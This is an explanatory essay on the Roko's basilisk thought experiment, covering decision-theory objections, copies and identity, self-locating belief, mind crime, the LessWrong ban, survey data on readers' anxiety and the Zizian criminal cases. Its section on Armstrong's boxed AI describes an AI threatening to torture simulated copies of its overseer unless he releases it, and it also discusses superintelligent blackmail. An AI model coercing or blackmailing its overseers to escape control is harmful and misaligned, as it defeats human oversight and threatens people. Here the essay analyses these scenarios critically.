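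Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite stakes with enormous finite ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, gives a version in which the victim is an AI that wants paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, and the resources would have made one paperclip, it should hand them over once the threat covers more than a trillion paperclips. The stranger can always name a bigger number, so the AI might want to change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

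Roko's argument puts a human in the AI's place, and when he answered doubts about the probability by pointing to 10<sup>50</sup> lives, he was doing what a mugger would do. In a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original description of the mugging, the economist Robin Hanson had suggested a way to block this move. The more people somebody claims to be able to affect, the less likely the claim should seem, so raising the stakes gains the mugger nothing. Yudkowsky noticed the awkward consequence that people who followed this rule strictly would have to reject even excellent evidence that they could affect a vast number of others, and SIAI was telling its donors that they could do that.

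### Multiplying the conditions

RationalWiki's editors list twelve conditions for the basilisk, among them that a human can meaningfully model a superintelligence and that the AI has no better use for its resources. All twelve are less likely to hold together than any one is to hold alone. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all twelve would be 1 in 4,096. At 10% each, it would be 1 in a trillion.

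Such calculations are easy to abuse, because splitting a prediction into enough steps can make almost any outcome look impossible. The conditions also overlap, since an AI that adopts timeless decision theory is much more likely to find acausal trade meaningful, and multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent makes the result too small. Half of the conditions concern simulated copies and would not apply to an AI that punished living donors.

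Roko's own estimate was much higher than one in a trillion. In December 2010, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm at around 1 in 500, about the chance of nine coin flips all landing heads. People buy insurance against smaller risks, so someone who believed the figure would not be much comforted to hear that the basilisk was improbable. She would need to know whether helping the AI made her any safer. The rival AIs and the lack of any reason to carry out the threat are both reasons to think it would not.

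Even a repaired version of the argument would not oblige anyone to accept its conclusion. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) points out that someone who asserts "P implies Q" may be arguing against P, as Roko was. One LessWrong commenter applied the same reasoning to decision theory, writing that a valid basilisk would merely be a reason to reconsider which theory to hold.

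## Why would anyone fear what is done to a copy?

An AI that tortures only a copy never touches the reader, who may have been dead for centuries by then. The story still presents this as a threat to her, because it runs together three claims:

- A simulated copy of a person could suffer.
- Its suffering would matter morally.
- The copy would be that person, so she should fear its pain as her own.

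Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. One LessWrong commenter granted that simulated people might lead rich lives, but wanted to give them no moral standing unless somebody had lawfully reserved the resources to run them. On that view, a copy's suffering could be real but morally irrelevant.

West Coast Stat Views finds it unsettling that characters in a simulation might be sentient, but doesn't think it should matter much that one of them has your name. The blog quotes a passage from Chivers's book that gives a reason to care more about a copy. If a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, then making one amounts to bringing you back to life.

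Someone can also think that copies matter because they are separate people. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes a writer who thought that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most like assault, since the other five survive. Exolymph responds with the example of ten conscious replicas of its author, which start to differ once they exist, and says that killing five of them would obviously be wrong. This disagreement is about death, for which a surviving copy might be some compensation, but a surviving copy does not relieve the pain of a tortured one.

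A reader has something to fear if she suspects that she may be the copy, or if she would hate to see anyone tortured. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* calls the threat meaningless to anyone who doesn't identify with the copy, because that person would not feel the torture and the AI would gain nothing from it. This is true only of a reader who is certain that she is the original and who cares about nobody else.

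### If the copy is you

According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky regards a person as a computation. If two computers run the same computation, there are two instances of the same person, and neither is the original in any way that matters. On this view, you should care about the other instance just as you care about yourself. The editors trace this view to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists whose members were already debating in the 1990s what would happen to identity if minds could be duplicated.

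Yudkowsky is more cautious about inexact copies. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, he says that a highly detailed model of him "may not be me", although it would think it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and would say so if asked. His view gives you a reason to fear for an exact copy, but it leaves open whether a simulation that an AI built for its own purposes would be close enough to count as you.

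The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a different argument that leads to a similar fear. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. People disagree about whether the traveller survives. Parfit thought that once you know what happened to the body and the mind, there is no further fact to find out. In his view, what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has memories, intentions and a character that continue yours, whether a brain or a machine carried them over.

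In another version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his replica on Mars. Although they are plainly two people, Parfit thought the dying man should regard the replica's future as about as good as surviving. If the prospect of the replica's happy life can console him, he should also fear its torture. Parfit's view therefore supports fearing what is done to a copy, even for someone who doesn't believe the copy is literally the same person.

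The usual objection is that as soon as the AI starts torturing a copy, the copy has experiences that the original never has, and from then on they are two people with a shared past. This is correct, but it doesn't settle what the original should have feared beforehand. You would be frightened to learn that somebody was going to torture you tomorrow, even though you will have experiences then that you are not having today. The tortured copy remembers being you, just as your future self will.

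Divergence does matter when the copy comes from an old record. Suppose an AI rebuilds a woman as she was at thirty, although she lived to eighty. At thirty she had two futures, one of which was terrible. At eighty she has no more reason to expect to feel the copy's pain than a twin's, because the copy continues her life from thirty, not from eighty. Parfit also thought people could reasonably care less about a future self as their psychological connections to it weaken.

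Many people will be unsure whether a copy's pain would be their own. In the comments on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a LessWrong post, one reader preferred a bargain that guaranteed a copy's survival to one that gave the copy a 1% chance, when his own chances were the same in both. Another replied that the guarantee is better only if surviving through a copy means anything, but that if you are unsure and give up nothing by taking it, you may as well. Avoiding the basilisk's threat does have a cost, which in Roko's post was all of a person's disposable income. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a copy's pain would be hers has to weigh a tenth of the threat against that full cost.

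RationalWiki suggests treating identification with copies as a choice, and warns that anyone who identifies with their copies gives considerable power to whoever can create them. This suggestion is more reasonable if Parfit was right that there is no hidden fact about identity to be mistaken about. Without that premise, it sounds like advice to believe whatever is convenient.

The claim that a good enough copy of you is you also raises a difficulty within the story. The AI is supposed to be in a hurry because people die every day that it doesn't exist. But if the claim is true, the AI can bring all those people back when it arrives by making good enough copies of them. An AI that accepted the claim would therefore have much less reason to threaten anybody for delaying it. It might still regret what people suffered in the meantime, or fear that humanity would die out before anyone built it.

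### Rebuilding the dead

The AI would also need enough information to make the copy. After a person's brain has decayed, the AI can work only from what she left behind, such as her writing, photographs and other people's memories of her. RationalWiki's editors object that the AI would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. As a brain decays, the physical details that distinguish it from other brains scatter into the surroundings, and eventually a great many different minds would fit the surviving evidence.

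A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording a single bit about each would take about 12 terabytes. A very prolific forum user who wrote ten million words would leave about 60 megabytes of text, roughly 200,000 times less than that. A commenter on LessWrong compared deducing a person from a little small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes.

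The comparison isn't entirely fair, because much of the detail in a brain may have no bearing on who somebody is, and human brains are alike in so many ways that an AI could fill in a lot of the rest. But the details it filled in from its knowledge of other brains would be ones she shared with everybody else.

This objection is strong for people who died long ago. It doesn't apply to someone who is still alive when the AI arrives, since the AI could scan her brain directly, and it may not apply to people who have paid to have their brains frozen. RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them. Deleting old posts would make the copy less accurate, but the AI could still torture it.

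Suppose the AI made a copy anyway, a woman with the reader's name, job and opinions about AI, but an invented childhood. On Parfit's view, the reader has little reason to fear the copy's pain as her own, because few psychological connections link them. But if simulated people can suffer, the woman's pain is as bad as an exact copy's would be. She also can't tell that she is a poor likeness, because her invented childhood feels like memory.

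### If you might be the copy

Even someone who doesn't care what happens to copies of herself would want to know that she isn't one. Stuart Armstrong used this concern in his February 2010 post, *The AI in a box boxes you*. In the post, Dave has built a superintelligent AI and shut it in a box, where it can only exchange text with him. As he is about to leave, it says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, start each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and inflict a thousand subjective years of torture on each copy that refuses to release it. Then it asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

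The blog Slate Star Codex calls this threat "simulation capture". In its retelling, a man answers that he doesn't really care about copies of himself. The AI replies that it already made the copies five minutes ago and that he may be one of them, so his indifference to copies doesn't protect him.

Suppose the AI made only 999 copies. A thousand beings are then having Dave's experiences, and 999 of them are inside the box. If Dave should think himself equally likely to be any of the thousand, the chance that he is a copy is 999/1,000, or 99.9%. With several million copies, he is almost certainly in the box.

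The figure depends on the assumption that the possibilities are "equally likely". The philosopher Adam Elga defends that assumption with a similar story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that they have made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the station, who is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that they never lie. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and that he ought to surrender.

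Elga argues for the even split using a thought experiment about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. In the morning both men wake with identical experiences. The coin has nothing to do with who anyone is, so a man who learned that he was Al should still give heads a 10% chance.

Now suppose that the man who wakes learns something odder: either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says he should still give heads 10%. This is the controversial step. If he is right, the probabilities have to come out as follows:

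| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

The probability of "heads and Al" must be a tenth of the probability of "Al", and also a tenth of the probability of "heads and Al, or tails and the duplicate". So "tails and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" must be equally likely. Tails has a 90% chance, so these get 45% each, and the two heads possibilities get 5% each. Each man should therefore think there is a 50% chance that he is Al.

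To support the controversial step, Elga changes the experiment so that the researchers let only one man wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. The man who wakes has learned nothing about how the coin landed. An objector might say that he should trust his memory of being Al and infer that the coin landed heads. But the duplicate, who wakes 90% of the time, would reason the same way.

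In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes notes that a principle of this kind has attracted many philosophers, and that people have used it to argue that we are probably living in a computer simulation. Elga applies the principle only to beings in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable. He calls it absurd to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person merely because a brain in a vat could have your experiences.

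Unlike Dr. Evil, who knows that the duplicate exists, Dave has only the word of an AI that wants to get out. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made the 999 copies, the simplest calculation gives him a 0.999% chance of being one. A rival method treats your existence as evidence for a world with more people you could be, which raises the chance to about 91%. But this method would also let the AI frighten Dave as much as it liked by claiming to have made more copies, as in Pascal's mugging, and many people take that as a reason to distrust it.

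In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson (2005) argues against Elga's principle even where the duplicates certainly exist. In one of his cases, a student called Dakota and her 999 duplicates sit in a thousand coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so gradually that neighbouring cells look the same. If Dakota must think herself equally likely to be in any two cells that look the same, it follows, cell by cell, that she must think a green cell and a red one equally likely, even while looking at green walls. Weatherson admits that Elga can repair this by tightening the definition of "indistinguishable", but Armstrong's AI would then need copies that match Dave very closely.

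Weatherson's more serious objection is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. You face a risk when you have good grounds for the odds, as with a fair die, and uncertainty when you have none. He thinks uncertainty is the default and that earning the right to put odds on something is "a cognitive achievement". Dave may be unable to tell whether he is in the box and still have no good grounds for putting the odds that he is at 99.9%.

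Dave may not need to know how likely he is to be a copy. Suppose he accepts a probability of 99.9% and cares about both himself and the world. If he refuses, he has a 99.9% chance of being tortured. If he agrees, he has a 0.1% chance of releasing the AI, since a copy's answer has no effect outside the simulation. He should refuse only if releasing the AI is more than 999 times as bad as torturing him. Now suppose he is certain that he is not a copy, but cares about each copy as much as himself. Refusing leads to the torture of 999 people and agreeing certainly releases the AI, so the same threshold applies.

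The two Daves have quite different beliefs about where they are but the same reason to act. In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam (2024) argues that probabilities about one's own location generally just encode, in practice, what an agent is trying to achieve, and that rationality doesn't dictate how to set them. If she is right, there is no correct answer when the AI asks Dave how sure he is, and what he should do depends on whom he cares about.

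One of Armstrong's commenters proposed fighting back with more copies. Dave could resolve that if he ever builds a superintelligence he can trust, he will have it simulate this moment far more often than the boxed AI could. It would throw a surprise party for every copy that refused, then give that copy a blissful existence. A Dave who might be any of these copies would then expect to do better by refusing. The plan is hard to take seriously, but it exposes a gap in the threat, because Dave can work out his chance of torture from the share of copies in one box only if nobody else is copying him.

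Armstrong's argument would fit the basilisk story well, because a future AI might be rerunning 2010 and the person reading Roko's post might be in the rerun. The threat would then be about what happens to her next, so she could not dismiss it by saying that copies are other people. Elga's principle gives this scenario little support, though, because no truthful source has told the reader that such reruns exist. A reader who is sure that computers cannot feel has a simpler reason to reject the scenario, since she can feel and so cannot be running on a computer.

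### If you care about the copy

A compassionate person can ignore both puzzles, because the amount of suffering is a reason to hesitate whether or not the victims resemble anyone. If Armstrong's AI tortured three million copies for a thousand years each, the total would be three billion years of torture, about as much as torturing everyone alive in 2010 for five months.

Threats to torture simulated people work because most people are compassionate. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that such threats would also work on a friendly AI, since it cares about simulated people, but not on an AI whose only goal is paperclips. In *The stakes of AI moral status*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that most people now treat AIs as tools, and he urges readers to take seriously the possibility that some AIs could suffer. Anyone he persuades has more reason to fear what a cruel AI might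 do to the minds inside it, even if none of them is a copy of a living person.

Compassion therefore doesn't explain why the basilisk would torture copies of its targets. Simulated strangers would be enough to arouse compassion, and a parent would probably be more frightened for a simulated child. Copies may even be poor hostages. As another commenter put it, if the copies are a moral burden, "they also get a vote". A woman who would rather endure torture than release a dangerous AI can assume that her copies, unlike strangers, would make the same choice, so she can refuse with something close to their consent.

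### Mind crime

LessWrong readers had met the idea of suffering simulations before Roko's post. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky warned that an AI could create them by accident rather than as a threat. An AI trying to predict people accurately may end up simulating them in detail, much as astronomers learned to predict the planets by calculating each one's position moment by moment. The best model of a person might then itself be a person. An AI could try out trillions of such models and delete each one that proved wrong, and if the models were conscious, it would have killed trillions of people.

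Yudkowsky wanted a test, which he called a nonperson predicate, that the AI could apply before it ran a model. The test must return 1 for every person but may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model is not a person. It could return 1 for many models that aren't people and still be useful, provided that it returned 0 for most of the models an AI needs. He admitted that he had only trivial examples of such a test. When a commenter asked why the AI couldn't solve the problem itself, he replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

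Bostrom later named this danger "mindcrime", according to a reference article by Yudkowsky and his co-writers. They apply the term to cases in which an AI's own thinking is "intrinsically doing moral harm", for example because trillions of conscious beings are suffering inside it. They say this could happen if the AI modelled humans too closely, if it simulated alien civilisations that it suspected of simulating *it*, or if parts of its own program became conscious.

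In these cases the simulated being is the victim, and the aim is to protect it. Harming it is wrong even if nobody outside the computer knows it exists. In the basilisk story, the AI hurts the simulated being to put pressure on somebody else, and the pain is useless to the AI unless someone foresaw it. Readers of the story worry about themselves rather than about what people might do to simulated minds, as readers of Yudkowsky's essay do.

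In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mentions that an AI might mistreat simulated minds to blackmail outsiders, or create them to make outsiders unsure whether they themselves are simulated. A basilisk that tortured copies would be committing mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, but it might also commit mind crime without torturing anyone. If it ran a sufficiently detailed model of a donor to predict how she would respond to a threat, the model might itself be a person who believed she was the donor, and the AI would delete her once it had the prediction.

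## Why was the post deleted, and who was frightened by it?

Yudkowsky first responded to the post in a comment beneath it. He quoted Roko's sentence about the person at SIAI who had nightmares, called Roko an idiot and wrote much of the rest in capital letters, though his reasoning was calmer than the capitals suggest. LessWrong reproduces the comment on its page about the basilisk.

Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would have a motive to carry out blackmail only against someone who had thought about it in enough detail. He concluded that people should avoid thinking about distant blackmailers and leave any worthwhile acausal trading to a friendly AI. He said he banned the post because it could give people "horrible nightmares" and give "distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail". He doubted, though, that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about such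 blackmail knew enough to do so in the necessary detail.

Yudkowsky ended with a note for readers who wondered why he was using capital letters for something that sounded crazy. He explained that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things", and said people should be extremely conservative about doing anything of that kind.

### The deletion and the ban

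According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He asked people to stop discussing the topic and said he would remove further comments about it.

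Yudkowsky didn't say who had suffered the damage or how he knew. It was probably not the person with nightmares, because Roko described those nightmares in the post, so that person must already have known the idea. RationalWiki's editors say that some commenters complained that reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of those commenters, or of people who wrote to him privately. Four hours is too short to learn whether anyone has come to lasting harm, so the notice is better evidence that a few readers were very upset that day.

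Yudkowsky had banned the topic but not Roko, who still deleted all his other posts and comments and left. He came back briefly in December with the comment about his regrets. He regretted even the first link that had led him to read about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. He wrote of having acquired "tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm" through small lapses of attention.

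That comment is the clearest first-hand statement of fear from the period. In July, Roko had used the threat as an argument against CEV, and by December he was describing it as a danger to himself. In between, Yudkowsky, the most influential person on the forum, had told him in capital letters that he had done something dangerous. It is hard to know how much of Roko's fear came from the argument and how much from Yudkowsky's reaction.

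The ban was hard to enforce. According to RationalWiki, moderators went through old threads and left pages full of "comment deleted" markers. People who wanted to discuss the subject wrote cryptic posts that avoided naming it, and for some months they called it "the Forbidden Post".

One user tried to end the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time he or she saw that a moderator had censored a post. The emails were meant to make some harmful regulation slightly more likely, and so slightly increase the risk of a global catastrophe. This was ordinary blackmail, since the user and the moderators existed at the same time and could talk to each other. But as with the basilisk, carrying out the threat made sense only as part of a policy, because sending the emails would not restore a deleted comment. RationalWiki's editors say that people on LessWrong took the threat seriously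 but that Yudkowsky didn't yield. He had recommended the same response to acausal blackmail.

The ban applied only to LessWrong. About two and a half years after Roko's post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit, where he discussed the basilisk and proposed an obscene new name for it. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept telling people their arguments were flawed but refused to identify the flaws, apparently because he thought doing so might be dangerous. He may have been sincere, but nobody else in the thread could tell whether he had a refutation.

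LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, a little over five years after the post, and published its own page explaining the argument and the affair. Moderators could still remove discussions they considered particularly poor.

### What Yudkowsky said he feared

In a long 2014 explanation on Reddit, which LessWrong's page also quotes, Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked. Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, and had promptly published it. Yudkowsky considered this a terrible thing to do to his readers, whether or not Roko was right.

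Yudkowsky also said he had never believed the original argument. He ignored the part about CEV, which he considered obviously wrong, and thought about the whole class of similar scenarios. He was afraid that "some unknown variant" might work even though Roko's version did not. He said he had forgotten that other people were not professionals in the field and would not generalize from it in the same way.

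The 2010 comment partly supports this account. In it, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI should cancel out the effects of other agents' blackmail, which would remove their motive for trying it. The danger in his comment comes from "distant" superintelligences, whereas in Roko's post the friendly AI itself was the blackmailer. Yudkowsky had apparently already replaced Roko's scenario with a different one when he wrote the comment.

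But he didn't tell his readers he had done so. In the comment, he never mentioned variants or said that Roko's own scenario was wrong. He wrote that what Roko "just did" might give superintelligences a worse motive. A reader in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that the forum's founder thought Roko's idea had merit. By 2014 the affair had become an embarrassment, which gave Yudkowsky an incentive to remember it in a flattering way. Still, he admits in his explanation that he misled people, and the explanation fits the earlier text reasonably well.

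His case for deletion did not depend on the argument being plausible. Suppose that a post has a probability *p* of containing, or inspiring, an idea that does harm *H*, and that leaving it up has a benefit *B*. Then deletion looks right if:

*p* × *H* > *B*

Yudkowsky said that ideas of this kind had no upside. If so, the benefit of leaving the post up, *B*, is zero, and any probability *p* above zero that the post was right is enough reason to delete it. He could therefore sensibly delete it even if he thought it was almost certainly wrong.

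This calculation leaves out the harm done by deleting the post. If that harm is *C*, deletion is right only when *p* × *H* is greater than *B* + *C*, so it matters a great deal whether *p* is one in ten or one in a trillion. *C* turned out to be large, partly because the ban attracted so much attention. *B* was probably not zero either, since Roko had been trying to point out a flaw in SIAI's plans, and a reader who believed him would have wanted SIAI to know about it.

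RationalWiki's editors emphasise that the ban harmed the people it was meant to protect. The comments under the original post included extensive refutations, and the discussions that moderators removed later usually contained many counterarguments too. Readers who had already heard about the basilisk and were losing sleep over it could no longer easily find the reasons to think it wouldn't work, but they could see that the forum's leading expert on such questions considered the subject too dangerous to mention.

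Yudkowsky defended himself with David Langford's story about a lethal image. The villains, he wrote, are the people who paint the image on walls, and the good people try to erase it. The comparison is less apt for an argument than for an image that kills everyone who sees it, whatever they believe, because someone can read an argument alongside its refutation and come away unharmed. Yudkowsky would have answered that a public refutation could help somebody repair the argument. For this reason, in 2014 he described one obstacle to the basilisk "with some reluctance" and said he was still withholding others.

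He did admit that deleting the post was an error, and RationalWiki quotes him as calling it "a huge mistake". It's unclear from the quotation whether he meant that the principle was wrong or only that the deletion had turned out badly. In the Reddit explanation, he regretted the yelling and the missing disclaimers but still defended the general rule against posting possible information hazards online. LessWrong's page now cites advice that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, which is harder to reconcile with a public ban.

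### Reports of distress

The earliest report of fear is about the anonymous SIAI associate with nightmares. It is second-hand and came from Roko, whose argument depended on it. But Yudkowsky, who worked at the same small organisation, treated the nightmares as real in his reply, so it is reasonable to believe that this person existed. We can't infer much about ordinary readers from one frightened employee or friend of an organisation whose staff thought about AI catastrophe every day.

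RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help after they mentioned the basilisk in their article about LessWrong, at a time when almost nobody else would discuss it. They say they created a separate article on the basilisk for this reason. They have not said how many people wrote, and they are open critics of LessWrong, so stories of psychological harm help their case.

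Still, the article makes the emails believable. It has a long section for people who are worried about the basilisk, with arguments against it. For readers who know the idea is rubbish but are anxious anyway, the editors recommend talking to reasonable people about other things and, if that doesn't help, seeing a therapist. They suggest that therapists will already know about scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done something wrong. The editors would have had little reason to write all this if they had only wanted to make fun of the forum.

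At least one former senior member of the institute publicly endorsed the idea. Michael Anissimov, its former advocacy director, told neoreactionaries, a political movement hostile to democracy, in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". His remark does not show whether he was frightened.

Gwern, a long-standing member of LessWrong, thought the phenomenon was exaggerated. He wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected, when they knew no such people and were often talking to members who were not affected.

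Gwern's impression is compatible with the emails. A handful of very anxious people could have written many emails to RationalWiki even if almost everyone Gwern talked to was unconcerned. He may also have underestimated their number, because LessWrong moderators removed comments about the basilisk, including any from people who were terrified of it.

### The 2016 survey

The only figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey. Many of the forum's readers had moved to other blogs by then, and the organiser hoped to reach both them and those who had stayed. The survey had a whole section on the basilisk because the organiser thought that one or two questions would invite speculation.

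RationalWiki's editors report the answers to one of these questions, which asked whether people had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The editors read this as evidence of "non-negligible ongoing concern" six years after the post, but a person who felt uneasy once in 2010 and never thought about it again could truthfully answer yes. The organiser also asked whether people were worrying about the basilisk at the time of the survey. Only 29 (1.8%) said yes, and another 60 (3.7%) said yes but that they worried about everything.

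A further question asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or longer | 25 | 1.6% |

Of the 804 people who had worried, 711 (88%) had never worried for more than an hour. The organiser gave this share as 93.8%, which is correct only if it includes people who had never worried. Of the 25 who had worried longest, four said they had worried for years.

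Only 331 respondents reported any anxiety, but 804 reported at least a few seconds of worry. Perhaps some of the 804 counted time spent wondering whether the argument worked. The figures for mild unease clearly depend on how people understood the words, so the figures for long periods of worry are probably more informative, though a few of those answers may have been jokes.

Fewer people believed the argument than felt uneasy about it. When the survey organiser asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1%) said yes, but eight of them had already said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Another 339 (23.1%) thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Because a few per cent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, the organiser regretted not also asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, which would have shown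 how many of the 75 to take seriously.

The answers about danger show a similar pattern. Counting those who also gave social reasons, 199 people thought basilisk-like thought experiments were dangerous because of decision theory, while 253 chose the option that they were socially dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish. More than half saw no danger in them.

The survey gives only weak evidence that fear made people donate more. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, SIAI's successor. But their most common donation was $10, far less than all of a person's disposable income. The organiser suspected that people capable of worrying about the basilisk were already more concerned about AI in general, which would explain the donations without any fear of punishment.

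Anxiety about the basilisk was much more common among respondents who had an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. This fits RationalWiki's advice to worried readers, which treats the problem much more as one of anxiety than of decision theory. It may also explain why refutations didn't help everybody.

These percentages cannot be applied to LessWrong's readers as a whole. The respondents were people who noticed the survey and were willing to answer its many questions, and they may have differed from other readers in how frightened they were. Someone badly upset by the basilisk might have left the community years earlier, or stopped at the first question that mentioned it. The organiser looked for people who had avoided the subject and found eight who refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the question about depression that followed the section. This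 check could not detect people who had left the community or quit the survey. On the other hand, people with a strong interest in the forum's history were probably more likely than casual readers to take part, and they had had more opportunities to worry.

The survey was also taken six years too late to show how people felt in July 2010. The safest reading is that many respondents had been briefly uneasy about the basilisk at some point, and a very small number had been unhappy for a long time.

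### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most notorious account of such fear is by Ziz LaSota, who moved in the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. Christopher Beam (2025), in The New York Times, describes her as preoccupied with the basilisk. He quotes her blog, where she says she came to expect unfriendly AIs to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

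LaSota's fear was almost the reverse of Roko's threat. She started from similar premises but feared that a coalition of all the *unfriendly* AIs would punish her for doing too much. If both threats were equally credible, they would cancel out, as in the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky might have counted her belief among the variants that worried him, although her distress does not make the threat any more likely to be real.

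Outsiders call LaSota and her associates the Zizians, and reporters have linked the group to six deaths. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. According to SFist's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (2026), the first death came in November 2022 in Vallejo, California. Tenants facing eviction allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword, and Lind shot one of them dead. On 31 December that year, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was stabbed to death in January 2025, and that month a US border agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

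Prosecutors have brought separate cases over these events. At the start of 2026, seven members of the Zizians were in jail in three states, awaiting trial (WHYY, *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges in 3 states*, 2026). One of them left a Maryland jail on bail that February (Scolforo and Whittle, *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*, 2026).

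On 24 June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) quotes an open letter in which she denies it. She is also charged with providing the gun that killed the border agent. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case and could face the death penalty if convicted.

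Maryland has charged LaSota with trespassing and with illegally possessing a gun and drugs, and federal prosecutors have charged her with possessing a gun as a fugitive. An older charge in Pennsylvania accuses her of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. None of the charges WTOP News describes is for a killing. By late June, a judge had granted her lawyers' request for an evaluation of whether she was competent to stand trial in the federal case.

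Futurism, a technology news site, has used the phrase "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult" in a headline, but the reports on the criminal cases give it little support, and nobody in them claims that fear of a future AI was the motive. The alleged attack on Lind in 2022 came as he was about to evict the group. SFist notes that he died a day after the local district attorney identified him as the only eyewitness to that attack. In the Pennsylvania case, the prosecutor has described a rift between Zajko and her parents. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) describes evidence that includes shell casings, a doorbell video and a list of mistakes that Zajko allegedly wrote afterwards.

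WTOP News lists artificial intelligence among the subjects on which the group appears to share radical beliefs, along with veganism, animal rights and gender identity. Beam reports that some rationalists have been asking whether their ideas played a part in what happened. Anna Salamon, then director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, told him that the community's belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody was already partway towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Many people on LessWrong took that belief seriously before Roko wrote his post.

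## How did a deleted post become famous, and how did the story change?

For almost seven months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, the thought experiment had no settled name. In the original thread, a user called jimrandomh had noticed that it resembled the lethal image in David Langford's story, but people on LessWrong mostly spoke of "the Forbidden Post". RationalWiki's editors trace the present name to 13 February 2011, when a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk" in a comment on a draft about ethics and superintelligence. They say the phrase only started trending on Google in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

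The new name probably helped. Roko's own title, which mentions altruists and quantum billionaires, means nothing to a stranger, while "basilisk" suggests a monster. The new name also draws attention to the danger of reading the post and away from CEV, which Roko wanted to change. Most later versions of the story leave out the lottery tickets.

### RationalWiki and MetaFilter

An outsider who heard of Roko's basilisk in 2012 had few places to look it up. Until LessWrong published its own explanation, the main public source was RationalWiki, whose editors disliked the forum.

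LessWrong's own page blames sites like RationalWiki for spreading the assumption that Yudkowsky banned the topic because members accepted the argument. The complaint is only half fair. In a 2021 copy of RationalWiki's entry, the editors state near the top that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true. But they add that some people take the argument "quite seriously" and that the forum advocates almost all of its premises, so a hurried reader could easily get the impression LessWrong complains about.

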